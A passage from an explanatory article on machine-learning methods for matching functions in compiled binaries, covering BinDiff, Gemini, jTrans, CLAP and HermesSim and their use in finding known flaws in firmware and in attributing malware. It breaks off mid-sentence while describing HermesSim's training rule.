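# Machine-learning search for similar functions in compiled software: finding known vulnerabilities, attributing malware, and the risk of misuse

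## How compiled functions are compared

Function similarity detection scores how alike two pieces of compiled code are, usually to find out whether they come from the same source code. Programmers write software in a language such as C as a collection of functions, each a block of code that does one job. A compiler translates the functions into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor runs. Most commercial vendors ship only the machine code, in a program file called a binary, and keep the source to themselves. An engineer who wants to know whether a router still contains a flawed function from an old library therefore has to search the machine code, where the function has usually lost its name and may look quite different from the engineer's own copy. Researchers have worked on this problem for more than twenty years. Most recent methods use machine-learning models that turn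 each function into a list of numbers, which makes it practical to search for one function among millions.

The flawed copies exist because programmers reuse code. A programmer who copies a buggy function keeps the bug even after the original developer has fixed it, as Kim, Kim and colleagues point out in *Revisiting Binary Code Similarity Analysis using Interpretable Feature Engineering and Lessons Learned* (2020). An N-day vulnerability (some papers write "1-day") is a publicly disclosed flaw that remains unpatched on some devices. Homologous functions are compiled functions that derive from the same source function, possibly in different versions.

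### One function in two forms

A small C function printed in Flake's *Structural Comparison of Executable Objects* (2004) shows why the search is hard. It takes two integers, a and b, adds 1 to b a total of a times, and then returns 1 if b is greater than 100 and 0 otherwise. The machine code listed beside it is 21 instructions long, keeps both integers in memory, and loops a times.

The loop only adds a to b, so a compiler set to optimize can replace it with a single addition and compute the answer from one comparison without any jumps, leaving about five instructions. When a is zero or more, the two versions give the same result, but their instructions look very different. Compilers offer these choices as optimization levels. O0 translates the source almost literally, O1 to O3 put increasing effort into speed, and Os aims for small size.

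The choice of compiler also affects which instructions a program contains. In *VexIR2Vec*, VenkataKeerthy, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) compiled the Findutils file-search programs with GCC and Clang, two widely used compilers, and found the instruction endbr64 4,682 times in GCC's output and 71 times in Clang's. Compiling for a different type of processor changes the instruction set altogether. In the paper's example, one step of a Fibonacci calculation takes six instructions on both an x86 processor (the usual kind in PCs) and an ARM processor (the usual kind in phones). When VenkataKeerthy and colleagues translated both versions into a common notation meant to hide such differences, they got 25 lines for x86 and 29 for ARM, with redundant steps in different places.

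Smaller changes appear even between two builds of the same program. *Graph-based comparison of Executable Objects* (Dullien and Rolles, 2005) lists three common ones: the compiler assigns values to different registers (the processor's few built-in storage slots), puts instructions in another order, or inverts the condition of a branch and swaps the code on its two sides. Compilers also inline functions, copying one function's code into another that calls it, which causes many matching errors.

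### What stripping removes and what tools recover

Machine code has no data types. Kim and colleagues note that it is not obvious from the code whether a memory cell holds a number, text or something else, and that even finding the boundaries between functions is hard. During development, a compiler can attach debugging information, which records function names and the matching lines of source code. Vendors commonly delete this information before release, producing a stripped binary. If the vendor has also built outside libraries directly into the program, the names of the library functions disappear too, leaving well-known public code unlabelled among the vendor's own.

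Analysts recover part of what is missing with a disassembler, a tool that turns the bytes back into readable instructions and estimates where functions start. IDA Pro (commercial) and Ghidra (free) are the usual choices. The disassembler also builds each function's control-flow graph, a diagram of its blocks (runs of instructions that always execute together) and the jumps between them. The unoptimized version of Flake's function has seven blocks and eight jumps or fall-throughs between them, while the optimized version can shrink to a single block. A second diagram, the call graph, shows which function calls which, but it has gaps because some programs look up the address of the next function only while they are running. Dullien and Rolles treated such calls as ordinary instructions.

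A decompiler goes further and reconstructs approximate source code, guessing at variables, types and loops. It cannot recover the programmer's original names or comments once they are gone. It also removes some differences between builds better than others. Decompiled code from x86 and ARM builds can look much alike, since both come out as C. But the optimized form of Flake's function contains no loop for a decompiler to recover, so the output would check whether a + b exceeds 100.

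### Fuzzy hashing and BinDiff

Before learned models, there were two main ways to compare compiled code, one of which works on raw bytes. An ordinary cryptographic hash reduces a file to a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single byte changes, so it can only confirm exact copies. A fuzzy hash tolerates small edits. *An evaluation of forensic similarity hashes* (2011) describes how the best-known tool, ssdeep, breaks a file into pieces at points that depend on the content, computes a small hash for each piece, and joins the small hashes into one signature. An edit inside one piece then leaves most of the signature intact. Matching files share runs of identical bytes in the same order, but the ssdeep documentation warns that a match does not prove two files are related and that users should examine every pair. The method suits lightly edited files, but recompiling the source with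 other settings can break up the runs of identical bytes throughout the file.

The other approach compares the shapes of functions and ignores their instructions. Thomas Dullien, who also publishes as Halvar Flake, built it into a program called BinDiff, which takes two whole binaries and pairs up their functions. In the 2004 version, every function gets a signature of three numbers, which count its blocks, the connections between them, and the calls it makes to other functions. Counted from the listing, the signature of Flake's example would be (7, 8, 0). If exactly one function in each binary has a given signature, BinDiff pairs them. It then compares the functions that each pair calls. These groups are small, so a signature shared by dozens of functions across the whole program is often unique within them, which lets BinDiff pair more functions. It repeats this process until it finds no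 new pairs.

Dullien and Rolles added further clues, including a way to match functions whose instructions have been reordered. Each type of instruction gets its own small prime number, and the program multiplies the primes together. Because the order of multiplication does not matter, two functions with the same instructions in a different order get the same product. Their overall method relies on the observation that a program's call graph stays largely the same across compilers and processors, though they conceded that inlining could break this. According to zynamics' *BinDiff Manual*, the current version of BinDiff, now open source, still starts from the graph's structure and works outward from secure matches.

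BinDiff suits two versions of one program, where most functions have a partner and neighbouring matches support each other. It is less suited to finding one function in a pool of a million taken from thousands of unrelated programs. Three small numbers are far from enough to identify a function in a pool that size, and the call graphs of unrelated programs give little evidence about which functions match.

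### Embed, rank, check

Learned models handle the larger search by giving each function a much more detailed signature. *A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure in three steps.

A model first converts every function into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers, so that similar functions have embeddings that are close together. Some models take raw bytes or instructions as input, while others take the control-flow graph or decompiled code. The set of functions to search is called the function pool.

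The second step is ranking. The function of interest, called the query, gets an embedding too, and a program scores it against every embedding in the pool. The common score is cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ². For lists of two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles and score 0. Some systems use the straight-line distance between the two points instead.

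Finally, a person reads the top candidates, because high scores don't guarantee that any of them is a true match. The query function may not be in the pool at all. Even a true match doesn't show whether the copy on the device comes from before or after the developers fixed the flaw.

Computing an embedding for each function and then comparing the embeddings makes the search fast. Marcelli, Graziano and colleagues (2022), in *How Machine Learning Is Solving the Binary Function Similarity Problem*, distinguish models that produce embeddings from models that take two functions at once and output a score for the pair. To check 50 known flaws against a million functions, a pairwise model would run 50 million times. An embedding model would run about a million times, once per function, and comparing the embeddings takes only simple arithmetic. The owner of the function collection can also store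 the embeddings and reuse them for the next query. The fastest learned model that Marcelli and colleagues tested needed 1.46 seconds per hundred functions, or about four hours for a million on their workstation.

The training data determines which functions a model treats as similar. Marcelli and colleagues call two functions similar if they come from the same source code, whatever the compiler, settings or processor. This definition makes examples easy to produce. Researchers compile each open-source project many times under different settings, use the debugging information to record which compiled functions share a source, and then strip the binaries. Shi and colleagues trained most of their models on roughly four million pairs, half of them matching.

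During training, one network embeds both members of a pair, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers so that matching functions move together and non-matching ones move apart. Engineers call this paired arrangement a Siamese network. A typical training rule takes a function f, a match p and a non-match q, and computes the penalty

max(0, m + d(f, p) − d(f, q))

where d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a margin that the researcher sets. The penalty falls to zero once q lies farther from f than p does by at least m. Marcelli and colleagues credit the Siamese design, together with this kind of margin, with significant improvements. They also found that research groups pick their pairs in different ways, which makes some training tasks much easier than others. If matching pairs always shared a compiler, for instance, and non-matching pairs never did, a model could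 score well by recognising the compiler.

### Reading the scores

Three measures are common in this field. Recall@k is the share of queries whose true match appears among the first k results or, where a query has many true matches, the share of those matches that appear there. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over all queries, of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct result. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a matching pair scores higher than a non-matching pair, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

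Suppose three queries have their true matches at ranks 1, 2 and 10. Recall@1 is then one third, recall@10 is 1, and the MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/10) / 3, or about 0.53. The average rank is 13 / 3, or about 4.3, which is how many results an analyst would read per query to reach the true match. Dividing 1 by the MRR gives only about 1.9, because this is the harmonic mean of the ranks, which depends mostly on the best-ranked matches. If the third match slipped from rank 10 to rank 1,000, the MRR would fall only to 0.50, while the average rank would rise to 334. Many papers report MRR@10, which, as Fan, Won and colleagues explain in *EXHIB* (2026), counts any match ranked below tenth as zero.

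Another weakness of AUC is that it does not depend on the size of the pool, while the analyst's workload does. With an AUC of 0.99, about one non-matching function in a hundred outscores the true match, so in a pool of a million, on the order of 10,000 wrong functions rank above the right one. Even in small pools, models with the same AUC can differ in how often they rank the true match first. In one of the tests by Marcelli and colleagues, with 100 wrong candidates for each right one, a model that processes instructions as text and a model that processes control-flow graphs both had an AUC of 0.81, but the graph model ranked the true match first for 28% of queries and the text model for 7%.

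Researchers disagree about how much compilation changes a function. Kim and colleagues built 243,128 binaries under 1,352 combinations of settings and concluded that the field exaggerates the differences. Simple counts, such as the number of calls into and out of a function, stayed largely similar across processors, and a plain model using a few such counts did about as well as a deep-learning tool. Marcelli and colleagues answered that this work varied one setting at a time, where even crude methods succeed. In their own tests, a fuzzy hash of raw bytes reached an AUC of 0.99 when only the compiler's version differed and 0.92 when only the optimization level did. It fell to 0.43, worse than guessing, when only the processor differed, and to 0.55 when everything varied. The best embedding model they rebuilt scored 0.87 on that last test, which is the more relevant one because someone searching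 a real device seldom knows how the vendor compiled the code.

Researchers also usually discard functions with fewer than five blocks because these contain too little to tell them apart. This may inflate the scores, and it at least narrows the range of functions they cover. The filter removed 18.2 million of the 26.8 million functions in the main dataset of Marcelli and colleagues. Flake's example has seven blocks at O0 and would pass the filter, but it would be excluded once a compiler had reduced it to one block.

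### Who runs the search

The owner or maker of a device uses a function with a known flaw as the query and the device's software as the pool. A hit points to a component that needs an update, even if the supplier never listed the software's components. *Compare, Port, Navigate* (Flake, 2005), presented at a security conference, already described, among other uses, recognising OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside an embedded device and carrying over its function names.

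Malware analysts reverse the query and the pool, searching for a new sample's functions among samples that someone has already studied. Dullien and Rolles tried this with two variants of the Bagle trojan, one of which an analyst had annotated in detail. In under 30 seconds, their program matched all but six functions in the new variant and carried over 1,514 of 1,524 comments. Only three of the matched functions had changed significantly, which left the analyst nine functions to read.

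An attacker can run the same search as the device's owner, with the same query and the same pool, because manufacturers often publish their software updates for anyone to download. Flake's summary of a talk on BinDiff listed attacking systems, analysing malware and detecting code theft as applications of one technique. A match is neither a working attack nor an installed fix, but it saves time. Dullien and Rolles observed that malware authors and software vendors both relied on machine code being slow to analyse. Malware authors wanted their programs to spread before detection caught up, and vendors wanted customers to install an update before attackers could compare the old and new versions and work out what it had fixed.

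## Gemini: searching firmware for known bugs, 2017

Firmware is the software that a manufacturer installs in a device such as a router, a camera or a printer. Manufacturers build much of it from free open-source libraries, and tend to pick the same ones. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *One Bad Apple Spoils the Barrel*, found 584 different outside components in 34,136 firmware images (an image is the complete software package for a device). Routers from every vendor used BusyBox, a bundle of basic Linux commands, and OpenSSL, but in different and often old versions. When a vendor released an image, its libraries were on average 1,948 days, or more than five years, behind the newest version. Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw from 2014 that lets an attacker read a server's memory, affected 380 of the images.

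Installing the vendor's updates often leaves the old library in place. Zhao and colleagues grouped 162 firmware images into 22 series, one per device, and found that the libraries changed in only six series. One camera line kept the same versions of BusyBox and a second library, both with published flaws, through 43 images and three major updates. *AutoFirm* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in 6,901 images from 21 manufacturers. In 67.3% of cases the outdated or vulnerable version stayed, and manufacturers that did update took 1.34 years on average.

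Both teams identified the version of each library and then looked up its published flaws. This method fails if the version is unreadable, as it was for about a fifth of the BusyBox copies that Chen and colleagues examined, and it can flag flaws in code that the vendor has switched off. Searching for the flawed function itself doesn't require a version number, but the search has to work across processors. Most of the firmware that Chen and colleagues collected ran on MIPS or ARM chips, while an analyst's copy of the flawed function usually comes from an x86 PC.

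### Genius and its 16 reference graphs

Gemini grew out of Genius, a system that *Scalable Graph-based Bug Search for Firmware Images* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) introduced to search firmware for known bugs. Genius represents a function as an attributed control-flow graph, which is a control-flow graph with eight measurements attached to each block. Six describe the block's contents: its strings, its numeric constants, and its numbers of calls, arithmetic instructions, transfer instructions (such as jumps) and total instructions. The other two describe its position in the graph: its number of offspring, meaning the blocks that follow from it, and its betweenness, which is high for a block that lies on many of the shortest routes between other blocks.

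To compare two graphs, Genius pairs up their blocks in whichever way gives the lowest total cost. Pairing a block that has measurements a₁, a₂, … with one that has b₁, b₂, … costs

(α₁|a₁ − b₁| + α₂|a₂ − b₂| + …) / (α₁ max(a₁, b₁) + α₂ max(a₂, b₂) + …)

where each α is a weight. Identical blocks cost 0 and blocks with nothing in common cost 1. Feng and colleagues set the weights by an automated search, which gave the number of offspring a weight of about 199 and the number of transfer instructions a weight of 6.5.

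Matching graphs this way is too slow to repeat for every function in a large pool, so the team borrowed a method from image search. They grouped a sample of functions into 16 clusters and kept the most central graph of each as a reference. The embedding of any other function is a list of 16 numbers that records how similar it is to the nearest reference graphs. A hashing scheme stores similar lists together, so each search compares the query with only a small part of the pool. Searching about 100 million functions took under a second on average.

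Producing the embeddings was the slow part, because each function still had to be matched against the reference graphs. Feng and colleagues report that nearly 90% of functions took less than 0.1 seconds, but functions with more than a thousand blocks took over four. Their firmware collection held about 420 million functions. At 0.1 seconds each, a single processor core would need sixteen months, although the work is easy to split among many cores. Choosing the reference graphs was also slow, because it required comparing every pair in the sample. For 100,000 functions, that is about five billion graph matchings, which took more than a week. More reference graphs would have described each function in finer detail, but the embedding time grows in proportion to their number.

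### From block counts to one vector

*Neural Network-based Graph Embedding for Cross-Platform Binary Code Similarity Detection* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced Gemini, which replaced the reference graphs with a small neural network. Gemini kept the attributed control-flow graph but dropped betweenness, leaving seven numbers per block. Including betweenness made extracting the measurements take eight times as long and slightly lowered accuracy, which the team attributed to overfitting (the network had fitted peculiarities of its training data).

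The network is a variant of Structure2vec, an earlier design for classifying graphs such as molecules. It assigns every block v a list of 64 numbers, written μ_v, which starts as all zeros. It then updates the lists of all the blocks together, five times over, by the rule

μ_v(t) = tanh( W₁x_v + σ( sum of μ_u(t−1) over the neighbours u of v ) )

Here t is the number of the round and x_v holds the block's seven measurements. W₁ is a table of learned weights that turns those seven numbers into 64. The sum adds up the lists that the neighbouring blocks had after the previous round, and σ transforms the total before the network combines it with the block's own data. The function tanh squeezes every result into the range from −1 to 1, which stops the numbers from growing round after round. In Gemini, σ has two layers:

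σ(l) = P₁ × ReLU(P₂ × l)

where P₁ and P₂ are further tables of learned weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Xu and colleagues found that two layers worked better than the single layer of the original Structure2vec, and that adding more did not help much.

In the first round every neighbour's list is still all zeros, so a block's new list depends only on its own measurements. The second round adds information from its direct neighbours, and the third from their neighbours. By the fifth round the list reflects blocks up to four jumps away (five by the paper's count). Two blocks with the same seven measurements can therefore have different lists if, for example, one is inside a loop and the other is just before the function returns.

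Finally the network adds up the lists of all the blocks and multiplies the total by one more learned table:

φ(g) = W₂ × (sum of μ_v(5) over all blocks v)

The result, φ(g), is the embedding of the function whose graph is g. The model is tiny by current standards, with 7 × 64 + 3 × 64 × 64 = 12,736 learned numbers in its four tables.

Because Gemini works from counts, its input stays the same when a compiler picks different registers or reorders the instructions within a block. But a security fix that adds one instruction also changes the input very little, which can make the patched function hard to tell from the vulnerable one.

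### Training on pairs

Structure2vec learned from examples with category labels, but similarity search has no categories, only pairs that match or don't. Xu and colleagues therefore trained the network in the paired, or Siamese, arrangement, scoring each pair by the cosine similarity of its two embeddings. Training adjusts the learned numbers to minimise

the sum over all pairs of ( cos(φ(g), φ(g′)) − y )²

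where y is +1 if g and g′ come from the same source function and −1 if they don't. A matching pair with a cosine of 0.9 adds only 0.01 to the total, while a non-matching pair with the same cosine adds 3.61.

This rule is stricter than the margin rule in the previous section, which stops penalising a non-match once it is far enough away. Gemini's rule keeps pushing unrelated functions towards opposite directions. Thousands of vectors can't all point away from one another, and the average cosine between them can't fall much below zero, so in practice the rule spreads unrelated functions apart.

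The team compiled two releases of OpenSSL with one version of GCC for x86, MIPS and ARM processors, at optimization levels O0 to O3. This produced 129,365 graphs. They used 103,363 for training, 12,854 for choosing the best version of the model and 13,148 for testing, and kept all compiled forms of a source function in the same group. In each pass through the training data, they paired every function with one random match and one random non-match. They drew these again for each pass, so the network rarely trained on the same pair twice.

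### Accuracy and speed

Gemini reached an AUC of 0.971 on 26,265 test pairs, compared with 0.913 for Genius. It scored higher both on small functions and on those with at least ten blocks. Part of Genius was reimplemented for the comparison, but two of its original developers, Qian Feng and Heng Yin, also worked on Gemini. Embedding size made little difference, and Gemini still scored higher when it used only 16 numbers per function, the same as Genius.

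The test functions were new to the network, but they were all OpenSSL functions from the same compiler. Zhao and colleagues later retrained the original Gemini design on functions from 1,192 libraries and got an AUC of 0.912. Their data also differed from the OpenSSL set in other ways, so the variety of libraries may not explain the whole drop. Adding counts of each function's blocks, connections between blocks, and variables raised the AUC to 0.953. In 2025, Shi and colleagues tested Gemini and other tools on a mix of processors, compilers and settings. Gemini ranked the true match first for 15.4% of queries, which placed it fourth of the five tools that could handle all the processors. The best tool did so for 90%.

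The gain in speed was much larger than the gain in accuracy. Xu and colleagues timed both systems on 3,037 graphs of different sizes from 16 firmware images. Once the graphs were ready, Gemini computed embeddings 2,400 to 16,000 times faster than Genius. Including the time to measure the blocks, it was 386 times faster on average, with a range from 28 to more than 11,000 times. These figures exclude disassembly, which takes a few seconds per file for both systems. Gemini is faster because it avoids graph matching. Its work grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks and consists of simple matrix arithmetic that ordinary processors handle well. A graphics card was 10% slower on average, because copying a small function's data to the card took longer than the calculation.

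Gemini also trained much faster than Genius. Five passes through the data took less than 30 minutes and gave better results than Genius, and the full 100 passes took under ten hours. Embedding the whole firmware collection took Gemini about 12 hours, but would have taken Genius months of processor time.

### The firmware searches

The collection came from the Genius project, for which Feng and colleagues had gathered 33,045 firmware images. They could unpack 8,126 of these, from 26 vendors. They searched the resulting 420,558,702 functions for two OpenSSL flaws in less than three seconds, then read the top 50 results for each by hand and confirmed 23 cases in total. For CVE-2015-1791, a flaw that lets a remote attacker crash a device, 14 images looked affected and 10 were vulnerable. For CVE-2014-3508, which leaks data from memory, 24 looked affected and 13 were vulnerable.

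In a second trial, they searched two recent firmware images of one router model for 154 vulnerable OpenSSL functions. They found 103 potential flaws and confirmed 16, although they list two of the 16 as already patched, including Heartbleed.

Whether a function should match its patched version depends on the task. The two usually come from almost the same source code, so they should match when the goal is to detect plagiarism, but someone looking for unpatched devices wants them to count as different. Xu and colleagues argued that no fixed similarity measure can serve both purposes, and made retraining part of the method.

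They searched the same collection for the same two flaws. An expert read the top 50 results and marked which were vulnerable. The team added these labels to the training data, gave the new pairs about 50 times the weight of the old ones, and trained for five more passes. They then embedded a random tenth of the collection and gave the expert a new list of top results to check. After one round, 42 of the top 50 results and 85 of the top 100 for CVE-2015-1791 were vulnerable. CVE-2014-3508 was harder because its fix adds a single instruction and leaves the control-flow graph unchanged, and the team needed three rounds to reach 41 of 50.

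More than 80% of Gemini's top results were vulnerable, compared with 20% and 26% for Genius on the confirmed counts. Xu and colleagues used the unconfirmed counts of 14 and 24 instead, which made Genius look better than it was. Otherwise the comparison favours Gemini. Genius had no help from an expert and searched the whole collection, whereas Gemini's lists after retraining seem to come from the random tenth. Manufacturers also reuse code so heavily that some of the later hits may have been near-copies of functions the expert had already labelled. The team gives no success rate for Gemini before retraining, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the network and how much from the expert. Both studies checked only the top of the list, so it is unknown how many vulnerable images they missed.

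Each flaw requires its own retraining. An experienced analyst took up to two hours to read 50 candidates, and Xu and colleagues put the total for three rounds at under 12 hours per flaw. At that rate, covering all 154 vulnerable functions from the Genius project could take more than 1,800 hours of expert time, or nearly a working year.

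## Graph matching, jTrans, CLAP and HermesSim: newer ways to represent a function

Gemini reduces each block of a function to seven counts. If Flake's example function subtracted 1 instead of adding it, and compared the result with 200 instead of 100, the counts and the embedding would stay the same. Between 2019 and 2025, researchers published designs that keep much more of the code. They differ mainly in whether the network receives a function as a graph of instruction blocks, a text made of instructions, a graph of how values pass between operations, or decompiled C.

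Flake's function is a hard test for all of them because its long, unoptimized form has seven blocks and a loop, while its short, optimized form is a single block without jumps.

### Comparing two graphs together

In *Graph Matching Networks for Learning the Similarity of Graph Structured Objects* (2019), Li, Gu and colleagues at DeepMind and Google started from the control-flow graph, as Gemini did. The team included Thomas Dullien, the author of BinDiff. They built an ordinary embedding network and a graph matching network, which compares two functions while it is still processing them.

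In both networks, each type of instruction, such as an addition or a jump, has its own learned vector, and a block starts as the sum of its instructions' vectors. This distinguishes an addition from a subtraction but drops registers, constants and the order of instructions within a block, so the limit of 100 in Flake's function is still missing. The blocks then exchange information with their neighbours over several rounds, much as in Gemini.

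The matching network adds a step to every round. It scores each block i of one function against every block j of the other, and turns the scores into weights:

a_ij = exp(s(h_i, h_j)) / (sum over all blocks k of exp(s(h_i, h_k)))

m_i = h_i − (sum over all blocks j of a_ij × h_j)

Here h_i is the current vector of block i, k runs over the blocks of the other function, and s is a similarity score such as the cosine. The weights add up to 1, so the sum in the second line is a weighted average of the other function's blocks, dominated by the most similar ones. The vector m_i is the difference between block i and this average. If the two graphs match block for block and all the weight falls on the matching blocks, every m_i is zero and the two functions keep identical vectors. Otherwise the difference feeds into the next round, where it can grow.

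The optimized form of Flake's function has only one block, so each of the seven blocks in the longer form gives it a weight of exactly 1. The network therefore receives seven large differences. It can learn that an optimizer causes differences like these only from training examples.

Li and colleagues compiled ffmpeg, an open-source video program, with GCC and Clang at several optimization levels, which gave about eight versions of each of 7,940 functions. On fixed pairs of test functions, with no pool to search, they report an AUC of 0.993 for the matching network, 0.977 for their embedding network and 0.961 for an open-source Google tool that uses hand-designed hashes. As in Gemini's test, the training and test functions came from the same project.

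### The triplet loss

The margin rule that Marcelli and colleagues credited with better results is usually known as the triplet loss, because it takes three functions at a time: a function G₁, a match G₂ and a non-match G₃. Li and colleagues write it as

L = max(0, d(G₁, G₂) − d(G₁, G₃) + γ)

where d is the squared straight-line distance between two vectors and γ is the margin. Suppose the margin is 1, the match lies at distance 2 and the non-match at 2.5. The penalty is 2 − 2.5 + 1 = 0.5, so training pulls G₂ closer to G₁ and pushes G₃ away. Once G₃ is at distance 3 or more, the penalty is zero and this triplet has no further effect.

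The rule depends only on the order of distances. A match at distance 2 is good enough if everything else is farther away, which suits a search that returns a ranked list. But no single distance separates matches from non-matches, since a distance of 2 might mean a match for one function and a coincidence for another. Many randomly chosen non-matches are already far enough away before training, so the network learns nothing from them and the choice of G₃ matters.

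For function search, Li and colleagues wanted each vector to consist of 128 bits, which take little space and are quick to compare. They used a different form of the loss:

L = [(s(G₁, G₂) − 1)² + (s(G₁, G₃) + 1)²] / 8

The score s is close to 1 when nearly all bits agree and close to −1 when nearly all differ. Like Gemini's rule, this version sets one fixed target for matches and another for non-matches. The team found it slightly more stable in training than the margin rule.

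### Why joint comparison is slow

The graphs in the ffmpeg data had about 55 blocks on average. In each round, the matching network scores every pair of blocks between two graphs, which is 55 × 55 = 3,025 scores for graphs of that size. With five rounds, comparing one query against a million such functions would take about 15 billion scores. The next query would take another 15 billion, because each function's vectors depend on the function it is being compared with and cannot be reused.

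An embedding network avoids this because its stored vectors can be reused for every query, and an index like the one in Genius lets a search skip most of them. Computing the vectors can still be slow. In *Understanding the AI-powered Binary Code Similarity Detection*, Fu, Lu and colleagues (2024) left one embedding model out of a firmware test because it would have taken more than six months to embed the roughly 651,000 functions.

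Li and colleagues recommend combining the two networks. The embedding network cuts the pool to a short list, and the matching network puts the list in a better order. For 50 candidates, the matching network would compute only about 750,000 scores.

### jTrans: machine code as text with jumps

Other researchers applied language-processing methods and treated instructions as words, as in the earlier models Asm2Vec, SAFE and PalmTree. This preserves the order of instructions, which the graph networks above lose inside each block. But instructions do not always run in the order they are written, because a jump may lead to an instruction hundreds of lines away.

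*jTrans* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) builds the jumps into a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, such as words, and gives each token a content vector plus a position vector. In every layer, it updates each token with a weighted mix of the others. The weights, called attention, come from a score for each pair of tokens, so distant tokens can influence each other.

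In jTrans, each instruction name and each operand is a token. Placeholders stand in for constants, for text strings and for the names of the program's own functions, which keeps the vocabulary small. Names of functions in outside libraries stay. Each jump becomes a token that gives the position of its destination, and this token's content vector is the same learned vector that marks the destination's position. If token i jumps to position j, then

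E_i = T_i + P_i, with T_i = P_j

where T is a content vector, P is a position vector and E is the sum that enters the network. The shared vector should give the pair a higher attention score than two unrelated tokens.

Wang and colleagues offer a proof of this, but it has a gap. The score can be written as E_i J E_jᵀ, where J is a table of learned weights. If the separate vectors are random with variance σ², a jump and its destination have an expected score of σ² times the sum of J's diagonal entries, while a jump and an unrelated token have an expected score of zero. The diagonal sum can be negative, but the proof replaces it with a quantity that cannot be, and the two are equal only for certain matrices. The experiments are better evidence. An ordinary transformer trained in the same way but without jump destinations had a recall@1 about seven percentage points lower.

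Training has two phases. In the first, the network fills in hidden tokens and predicts hidden jump destinations, which requires no labels. It chose the right destination out of 512 possible positions 92.9% of the time. The second phase uses the triplet loss with cosine similarity in place of distance:

L = max(0, ε − cos(f, g⁺) + cos(f, g⁻))

g⁺ is a match for f, g⁻ is a non-match and ε is the margin. The signs are reversed because cosine increases as functions become more alike. The team built the dataset, BinaryCorp, by compiling 48,130 programs from the Arch Linux package collections with GCC at five optimization levels. They held out whole projects for testing.

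In pools of 10,000 functions, jTrans ranked the true match first for 62.5% of queries, compared with 32.0% for the best earlier tool. In pools of 32, it did so for 96.2%. Its success rate also depended on the compiler's optimization levels. It was 73.6% when one version was compiled at O2 and the other at O3, but only 49.9% between O0 and O3. All the programs were for x86 processors, so the test mainly measured robustness to optimization levels.

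For the long form of Flake's function, jTrans keeps the instructions in order, the registers, and the link between the end of the loop and its start, but replaces the number 100 with a placeholder. The short form has no jumps, so jTrans's special treatment of jumps doesn't help, and the network has to match two texts with few words in common.

### CLAP: plain-English descriptions as training labels

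Several of the same researchers later argued that the placeholders throw away useful evidence. *CLAP* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) keeps constants, strings and the names of outside functions in its input, so the 100 in Flake's function now reaches the network. A tokenizer splits rare items into smaller pieces, which keeps the vocabulary manageable without placeholders. CLAP also keeps the shared vectors for jumps.

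The larger change is in the training. Wang and colleagues wanted to pair each compiled function with an English description. The language model they used, GPT-3.5, was poor at explaining machine code, so they had it explain the source code and attached each explanation to the compiled versions. They asked for brief summaries without details that compilation destroys, such as variable names. GPT-3.5 produced 2.6 million explanations. The team trained a smaller language model on half of them, used it to write more, and ended up with 195 million pairs of machine code and text.

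Training then sets a matching puzzle. One network turns the machine code into a vector a, another turns the text into a vector t, and the penalty for function i is

L = −log( exp(a_i · t_i) / (sum over j of exp(a_i · t_j)) )

The dot denotes the dot product of two vectors, which is large when they point the same way. The sum runs over all 65,536 descriptions in a batch, and the fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right one. The penalty is about 11.1 for random guessing and zero for a certain, correct answer. This rule, InfoNCE, pushes each function away from 65,535 wrong descriptions at once, whereas the triplet loss uses a single non-match.

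A sentence such as "adds two numbers and checks whether the total exceeds 100" describes both forms of Flake's function. If training moves the vectors of both forms towards the vector of that sentence, it also moves them towards each other, even though no one has labelled them as a pair. However, CLAP would have to generalise to the short form, because Wang and colleagues removed compiled functions with fewer than three blocks from the training data.

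In pools of 10,000 functions, CLAP ranked the true match first for 83.6% of queries (83.3% in the paper's introduction) without any training on similarity pairs. A fully trained jTrans reached 57.1% on the same test, a smaller version of BinaryCorp. Between O0 and O3, CLAP succeeded 71.9% of the time. The comparison may somewhat favor CLAP, since its training code came from Ubuntu packages and the test code from Arch Linux, and the two systems distribute many of the same programs. In their tool comparison, Shi and colleagues list both jTrans and CLAP as unable to match code across processors.

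An analyst can also use descriptions to classify functions, by writing one sentence for each category, such as a type of encryption. CLAP then picks the sentence closest to an unknown function. With 18 network protocols as the categories, this beat the best earlier model by 6%, although that model had trained on labelled examples and CLAP had not. With 17 encryption algorithms, CLAP did slightly worse than the best earlier model. Summaries are less suited to finding unpatched flaws, because a function's summary would usually read the same before and after a one-line security fix. Training on summaries therefore does little to teach the network to tell the two versions apart.

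### HermesSim: a graph of what the instructions do

He, Lin and colleagues reject the comparison with text in *Code is not Natural Language* (2024). Swapping two independent instructions, moving a piece of code further down or using a different register leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, but each change gives a transformer different input. The network needs many examples to learn to ignore such changes. In a shorter article with the same title, He, Weng and Chen (2023) liken machine code to a language made up of verbs and pronouns, because registers only refer to values that other instructions produced.

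Their system, HermesSim, removes these differences before the code reaches the network. It uses Ghidra to translate a function into a common notation, then builds a graph whose nodes are operations and constants. Data edges connect each operation to the values it uses, and control edges show where branches lead. Effect edges record the order of operations only where it matters, for example when a function call might read memory that an earlier instruction has written. Finally, HermesSim deletes the registers and joins each operation directly to the operations that produce its inputs. It keeps registers that already hold a value when the function starts, because they usually carry its arguments.

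The short form of Flake's function becomes, roughly, two arguments that lead to an addition, then a comparison with 100 and a return. The compiler's choice of temporary registers does not affect this graph. The graph keeps the 100 if that number is common enough in the training data, and otherwise replaces it with a general marker for an integer. The long form's graph contains the loop and, because this form keeps its numbers in memory, extra reads and writes with effect edges between them. He et al. call the clutter from temporary memory the "dirty effect problem" and suggest a clean-up step as future work, though that step would not remove the loop.

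The network that processes the graph is small, with 388,000 learned numbers, compared with 87.9 million in jTrans. The training rule works on pairs and has fixed targets:

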